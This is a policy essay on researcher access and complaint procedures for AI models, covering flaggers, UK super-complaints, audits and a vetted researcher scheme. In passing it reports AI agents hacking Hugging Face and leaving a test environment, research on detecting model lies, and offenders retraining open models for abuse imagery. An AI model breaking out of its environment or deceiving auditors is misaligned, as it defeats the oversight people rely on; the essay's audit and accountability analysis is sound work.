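Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. If a developer later finds a fault, it can release a corrected version but cannot change or recall the copies people have already downloaded. AISI acknowledges that checks on a base model before release "cannot fully prevent misuse".

People can also make a downloaded model more harmful. According to the UK Government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders train ordinary models on large collections of abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the retrained models to other offenders.

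It is still worthwhile to report a problem to the original developer, who can correct the next version, publish a filter and warn companies that use the old version. But the developer may have no control over a modified copy, so the flagger should also contact the site that hosts it. The DSA's approach works well here because the file has an address and the host can remove it.

Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act shows how the law could support this. The section, which had not taken effect by August 2026, will make it a crime in England and Wales to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Other sections create similar offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. A website that unknowingly hosts such a tool for a user can avoid liability by removing it promptly after learning what it is, and a flagger's report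 could give the host that knowledge. The government's factsheet says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse, not at AI developers.

In the EU, a trusted flagger could already report a modified model to its host if the file is illegal under EU or national law. The report would get priority if the host counts as an online platform. Removing the file would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. It would also not help with an ordinary model that gives bad first-aid advice, because that file is lawful. Flaggers can warn the companies that use such a model, but they cannot reach everyone who runs it privately.

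### Super-complaints

Reports about single faults work poorly when a problem affects many models or a developer refuses to fix it. The UK has a procedure for similar problems on online services. Since 1 January 2026, eligible organisations have been able to make a "super-complaint" to Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, about features or conduct that create a material risk of significant harm.

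Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) sets out who can use the procedure. An organisation must:

- represent users of online services, the public or a particular group;
- be able to act independently of the services Ofcom regulates;
- regularly make a significant expert contribution to public discussion of online safety;
- be likely to take account of Ofcom's guidance.

The third condition would exclude many new groups and some competent but low-profile ones, such as the poisons helpline. The rules on evidence are a better model. An organisation must give Ofcom enough information for it to verify the organisation's claims and be satisfied that the evidence is relevant, current and objective. Organisations whose evidence may include illegal content can raise this with Ofcom before submitting anything.

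Ofcom tells the organisation within 30 days whether it is eligible. If the complaint meets the other requirements, Ofcom usually responds within 90 days and publishes its response. It does not have to agree with the complaint or take action against anyone. The AI Act does not guarantee a published response when its scientific panel sends an alert.

A super-complaint can be about harm from lawful content. It can also be about damage to freedom of expression, which would partly address the worry about state pressure. If a developer responded to flaggers' reports by making its model refuse ordinary questions about drugs or sex, a free-expression group could test the refusals and complain to the regulator. Users could not do this themselves if they never learned that the model had changed.

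If EU lawmakers copied the procedure, the Romanian charity could test five models, find the same dangerous advice in four of them and ask the AI Office to investigate. Under Ofcom's rules, a group complaining about a single company must also show that its complaint is particularly important or that the problem affects a particularly large number of people. A complaint about a fault in a model that dozens of products use should meet that test fairly easily.

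The UK procedure applies only to services that the Online Safety Act regulates, so it does not yet cover every chatbot. A minister told the Commons in May that the government had taken powers to extend requirements on illegal content to unregulated chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament. Those requirements would not cover answers that are dangerous but lawful.

The timetable would also need to change for AI models. Ofcom's two periods add up to about four months, and by then a developer may have replaced the model and could argue that the complaint is out of date. The AI Office should therefore test the newest version for the same fault before closing a complaint, and the developer should have to keep the old version available to the AI Office until then.

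## A vetted researcher scheme for AI models

A charity that tests a chatbot can show that the chatbot gives dangerous answers, but not how many people received them or whether the developer already knew. Only the developer has the records that would show this. A vetted researcher scheme for AI models would give approved outsiders a legal right to see those records and, for some projects, to access parts of the model.

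### What researchers could request

Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Some had dropped projects because they could not get enough access to suitable models, and others had results they could not explain because the developer had not disclosed how it built or trained the model. Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would let trusted researchers do more than paying customers can, such as training a model further. Each project would get only the access it needed, much as the DSA limits vetted researchers to necessary data.

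A legal scheme could also cover the company's own records. The requests below run roughly from least to most sensitive:

| Request | A question it could answer | Main danger | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage statistics | How many people ask a chatbot for medical advice, and in which languages? | Figures for very small groups could identify people | Remote interface that returns only totals |
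| Incident records | How long did the developer take to notice that an agent had left its test environment? | The records may describe flaws that attackers could still use | Remote interface for repaired flaws, secure room for the rest |
| Safety test results | Did the developer release a model despite a bad result? | Details of weapons tests could help criminals | Secure room for dangerous subjects, remote interface for others |
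| Deeper query access | Do a model's internal calculations differ when it lies? | Competitors could work out how the developer built the model | Remote interface with a log of every query |
| Models without safeguards | How much could a model help a novice grow a dangerous virus? | The researcher could misuse the model | Secure room |
| Training data | Does bad medical advice in Romanian come from the texts the model learned from? | The data may contain personal information, copyrighted works and trade secrets | Staff run the researcher's code |
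| Weights | How cheaply could a thief remove the model's safety training? | Nobody can undo a leak | Staff run the researcher's code, or a secure room at the developer |

In a secure room, researchers work on a computer that they cannot copy anything from. Alternatively, researchers write the code for an analysis and staff run it, so the researchers never see the data or the weights. Someone then checks the results before releasing them. Researchers could first test their code on a mock model and mock data, so that it works when staff run it on the real ones.

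Incident records would be especially useful because developers don't have to report every serious incident. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, since the law defines critical incidents narrowly.

The order of the last few rows is debatable. A researcher given a model without safeguards may see none of its internal calculations, yet could do more harm with it than with a technical description of how it works. A scheme should therefore judge each request by the harm the researcher could do with the access, as well as by how far the access reaches into the model.

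### What outside testing can miss

Most outside testers can only send a model questions and read its answers, which is known as black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that these testers can prove that a fault exists but not that there are none, because nobody can try every possible question. Testers also cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it.

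White-box access lets testers see a model's weights and internal calculations and train it further. Grey-box access gives them some of this. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. From outside, the team can only collect examples, but with access to the model's internal calculations, it could search them for any trace of a user's politics. Finding none would be strong evidence that the model doesn't adapt to them. Few models would show no trace, though, because a capable model's calculations will usually reflect what a user has just written.

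Cen and Alur (2024) are more cautious in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, and point out that it shows how a system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They leave open when auditors need deeper access.

Cen later tested this with Goyal and Ho in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, varying each network's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could access.

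More queries and a larger network helped measure bias between two groups much more than access to the model's internals did. Access to internals helped much more in detecting when a developer had secretly replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different question. Networks given only the final answers detected this no better than chance, however many queries they got.

In the third audit, the networks had to detect lies by four language models. Goyal and colleagues scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks averaged 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no access to the models' internal layers. With access to one layer, they reached 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding more layers barely improved the scores.

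A regulator could use results like these to grant access to one layer instead of the whole model, or extra queries instead of any internal access. But the first two audits used tiny models with five inputs each, and the lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Even with the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so generous access would not yet let a researcher certify that a model is honest.

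Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest giving evaluators more access the more a model has changed. Black-box access and minimal information may be enough for a minor update. A significant jump in capability might call for grey-box access and substantial information, and a step change might call for white-box access and comprehensive information. They want to clarify what counts as the "appropriate" access that the Code of Practice promises evaluators. Their levels would also suit a researcher scheme, except that a minor update can still cause a serious problem, for example by weakening a safeguard for teenagers.

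### Adapting the DSA's conditions

Most of the DSA's seven conditions for vetted researchers would work for AI models with some changes.

**Affiliation to a research organisation** makes sense as a requirement for sensitive requests, because authorities can hold an institution responsible for a leak. Requiring it for usage statistics or extra queries is unnecessary and would shut out the many people who study AI models outside universities. Independent researchers could make sensitive requests through a university or non-profit willing to take responsibility.

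The scheme should keep the requirement that researchers disclose their funding, and should state that this covers free credits, computing power and early access to models. These can be worth more to a laboratory than a small grant.

The DSA's **data security** requirement would not work for AI models in its present form. Applicants must prove that they can protect the data, and no ordinary university could protect the weights of a leading model against a foreign intelligence service. If the data stays with the developer or a specialised third party, that host should be responsible for most of the security. Researchers would still need an identity check, security training and a contract with penalties.

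Access should also be necessary for the research and proportionate to it, but a researcher looking for unknown faults cannot list every prompt in advance. The authority could instead approve a subject, a level of access and a maximum number of queries.

**The link to systemic risk** should use the DSA's broad categories, because the AI Act's narrower definition might exclude cheaper models.

**Free publication** should remain the rule, with the same exception for dangerous details as in flaggers' reports.

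The remaining condition, **independence from commercial interests**, is the hardest to adapt.

### Would company money exclude most of the field?

In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics AI models or computing power, six of them run by OpenAI and Anthropic. A team that accepted free credits for an earlier study has received something of value from a company it may now want to investigate. Non-profit evaluators often have closer ties to developers. For example, three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI.

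The DSA disqualifies researchers only for commercial interests relevant to their project, but almost every AI project is relevant to every large developer. On a strict reading, anyone with an Anthropic grant would be ineligible to study Anthropic or its competitors, which would exclude many of the people who know the most capable models best. A very loose reading would let a paid consultant to one developer see another developer's confidential information.

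A useful compromise would be to consider researchers' grants and past contracts without automatically excluding them, as the Commission does with its own AI experts. The scheme could exclude current employees, shareholders and paid consultants of AI developers, but only require researchers to disclose credits that any academic can get on standard terms. The free queries that a developer has to provide under the scheme should not count against researchers' independence, or they would lose their independent status by using the scheme.

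This would still leave some conflicts of interest. A laboratory that depends on one company's credits may avoid criticising that company even if the credits are available to everyone. Public computing grants would reduce this dependence more than stricter vetting would.

### Eighty working days

Under the DSA, the coordinator has 80 working days to decide on an application. At five days a week, that is 16 weeks, or about 3.7 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Over a wait of t months, the longest time horizon therefore grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6):

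| Procedure | Wait in months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| DSA decision, then amendment and mediation | About 8 | 4.7 times |
| DSA decision alone | 3.7 | 2.0 times |
| Decision in 20 working days | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| Decision in 5 working days | 0.2 | 1.05 times |

The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If a team applied today to study such a model and the trend continued, the best models would manage tasks of about 55 hours by the time the team got its answer.

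The comparison matters most for research on what the newest models can do, since Kinniment and colleagues measure time horizons mainly on software tasks. A four-month wait does less harm to a study of how teenagers use chatbots. Older models also remain in other companies' products, so findings about them can still be useful. But a researcher who wants to warn the public about a dangerous ability may get access only after a more capable model has replaced the one they applied to study.

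**Standing accreditation** would let an authority check a researcher's affiliation, independence and security training once, then examine only the purpose and necessity of each project while the accreditation lasted, perhaps for two years. This would have helped the Dutch team that asked for TikTok data, because two of the five grounds for refusing its request concerned the applicants themselves. Researchers would have to report changes, such as a new consulting job. Large universities would probably get accreditation first, so the authority should reserve some capacity for newcomers.

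Another option is **pre-agreed data packages**. The law could require every developer to prepare the same monthly usage figures, incident list and safety test results for each model. Any accredited researcher could then get them within days, without arguing about whether the data exists. But the packages would cover only the questions somebody thought of in advance, and developers would lobby to keep embarrassing categories out. Researchers should therefore help revise the contents every year.

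**Short deadlines** may not prevent delays. The DSA already has a deadline, but coordinators can extend it without limit. An overworked authority could also meet a 20-day deadline by refusing every difficult application. If the authority missed the deadline, the law could treat a request for usage statistics as approved, but doing the same for access to a model without safeguards would be reckless.

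Packages for accredited researchers would save the most time on routine requests. For other projects, the authority could approve a research question rather than a specific version of a model, so a team could switch to a newer version without reapplying. Developers should also keep old versions available, as Bucknall and Trager recommend, because otherwise nobody could repeat a study after an update.

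Developers would keep their head start if researchers' right of access began only when a model reached the market. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay on an AI safety forum, warns that the gap between what employees and outsiders can use may grow.

### Leaks and private conversations

Developers' strongest objection is security. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders with deep access could leak methods for getting around safeguards or misuse an unprotected model themselves. Someone who works with several developers could also unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another.

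Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. The comparison is imperfect, since those inspectors work for one international agency and vetted researchers would come from many universities. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But they admit that developers may find it harder to enforce rules on visitors than on employees. That is a good reason for legal penalties and for keeping the weights on the developer's premises, but not for refusing to give researchers usage statistics.

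*Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, also recommends that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical testing. For the most dangerous requests, an AI scheme could borrow the DSA rule that lets coordinators take more time when sharing data might threaten the EU's security.

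Private conversations need different protection. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, often in enough detail to identify them even after their names and email addresses are removed from the records.

Most research on usage doesn't require anyone to read the conversations. Staff could run a researcher's code on them and release only aggregate figures. OpenMined's *DSA Article 40 after EDMO* recommends this method for platform data, with a log of every query, a minimum group size and a check of the results. OpenMined makes tools for this, so it has an interest in recommending it, but the method suits chatbots well. A team that asked how often people mention self-harm after midnight would get a percentage without seeing any messages.

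Burnat and Davidson argue that the barriers to safe access are institutional rather than technical. They propose techniques such as differential privacy, which adds small random changes to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data was included. They are probably right about usage statistics. Charnock and colleagues are less optimistic about access to the models themselves, because privacy-preserving tools are still too inefficient and cumbersome to use reliably on very large computations. Until those tools improve, research on model weights will depend more on locked rooms and trusted staff.

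### Trade secrets and the right to publish

Two investigations by METR in 2026 show how developers can protect secrets after giving outsiders access. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face incident. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

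METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

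This is a serious reason, since helping competitors build more powerful models faster could increase the risks METR was studying. But readers cannot check whether each redaction was necessary, and Anthropic, which made the redactions, was also the subject of the report. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. A vetted researcher should have the same right in every project.

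An authority should decide questions about trade secrets, as under the DSA. Casper and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate. The same authority could rule on redactions before publication, perhaps within ten working days. The DSA's rules allow confidentiality agreements between researchers and companies, so an AI scheme should state that no such agreement can give the company a veto over the findings.

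### Who would handle the applications

Regulators have good reason to worry about their workload. Under the DSA, coordinators are not known to have approved any applications for non-public data, and AI requests would raise harder technical questions. The AI Office would also need to find people who understand both tests for biological weapons risks and data protection law.

The AI Office would not have to vet every researcher itself. Following the approach in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, universities could accredit researchers for access to usage statistics and extra queries, while the AI Office handled requests for unprotected models, training data and weights. Universities have a reason to be lenient with their own staff, so the AI Office should check a sample of their decisions and be able to withdraw a university's power to accredit.

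Developers would need staff too. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard procedures and a dedicated contact person, so that each project does not begin with weeks of negotiation. Small developers might still struggle, so the law could exempt them from all but the simplest requests unless their models were unusually capable.

Researchers may face further delays after approval. Lavinda, a chemist at an American university, had obtained 25 places in a developer's programme and asked her university whether her students could use them. Eighteen days later, she had received only an automatic acknowledgement. This was a single case, and she did not know what the university was doing internally, but it suggests that universities should settle their own rules before researchers apply.

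### The UK's three routes

Unlike the EU, the UK does not yet have a system of researcher access for online safety, though the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to create one. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes the plans of the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, a publicly funded group whose report Boutopoulou led.

The taskforce recommends developing three routes to data together. Researchers could collect public data by scraping, with clearer guidance first and a legal safe harbour later. Users could donate their own data. An independent intermediary with legal powers would provide data that only the platforms hold, once the government had settled its funding, technical design and governance.

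These routes would work fairly well for AI models. Sending a chatbot thousands of questions is roughly like scraping. Users could donate their chat histories, which would let researchers study real conversations with consent. But volunteers may differ from other users, and people who have become dependent on a chatbot might be especially unlikely to take part. Researchers would need to go through the intermediary for usage records and internal test results.

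An intermediary has an important advantage over a DSA coordinator because it could prepare data and run a secure environment itself, whereas a coordinator mainly decides whether and how the company must provide access. But an intermediary that stored conversations from several chatbots would be an attractive target for hackers, so it should run researchers' code on each developer's own systems where possible.

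The UK's power covers online safety research. It would probably help with a study of chatbots and teenagers if the chatbot came under the rules, but not with a request for a developer's weapons tests. The EU's written procedure is more advanced, but British researchers may benefit if their government learns from the EU's problems before building its own.

### Proposals for a legal right

Proposals to give outsiders a legal right to study AI models predate the current AI rules. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early essay on controlled access, suggested that governments could require developers to let outsiders study models in large-scale use. Pierri and colleagues later called for the EU to close the gaps around DSA data access, most urgently for large language models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits of the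 most advanced developers, according to Goyal and colleagues. An audit requirement alone would not let a university choose what to investigate.

As of early December, no one appears to have published a detailed EU proposal to give outside researchers access to general-purpose models. Lawmakers could extend Article 40 of the DSA to these models and reuse its portal and procedures. But Article 40 would not cover a very capable model with few users, and extending it would send more applications to the regulator in Dublin.

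A new article in the AI Act would fit better. The AI Office already supervises these models, and the law could base the level of access on both a model's capabilities and how widely people use it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the right of access covers models that a company uses only internally, because the Act exempts research and testing before release.

Revising the Code of Practice would be the quickest option. Its signatories could agree to let an independent body choose the evaluators who get free access to models after release. Access to usage statistics and incident records would probably still require legislation, because the Code provides those evaluators with access to models but not to company records.
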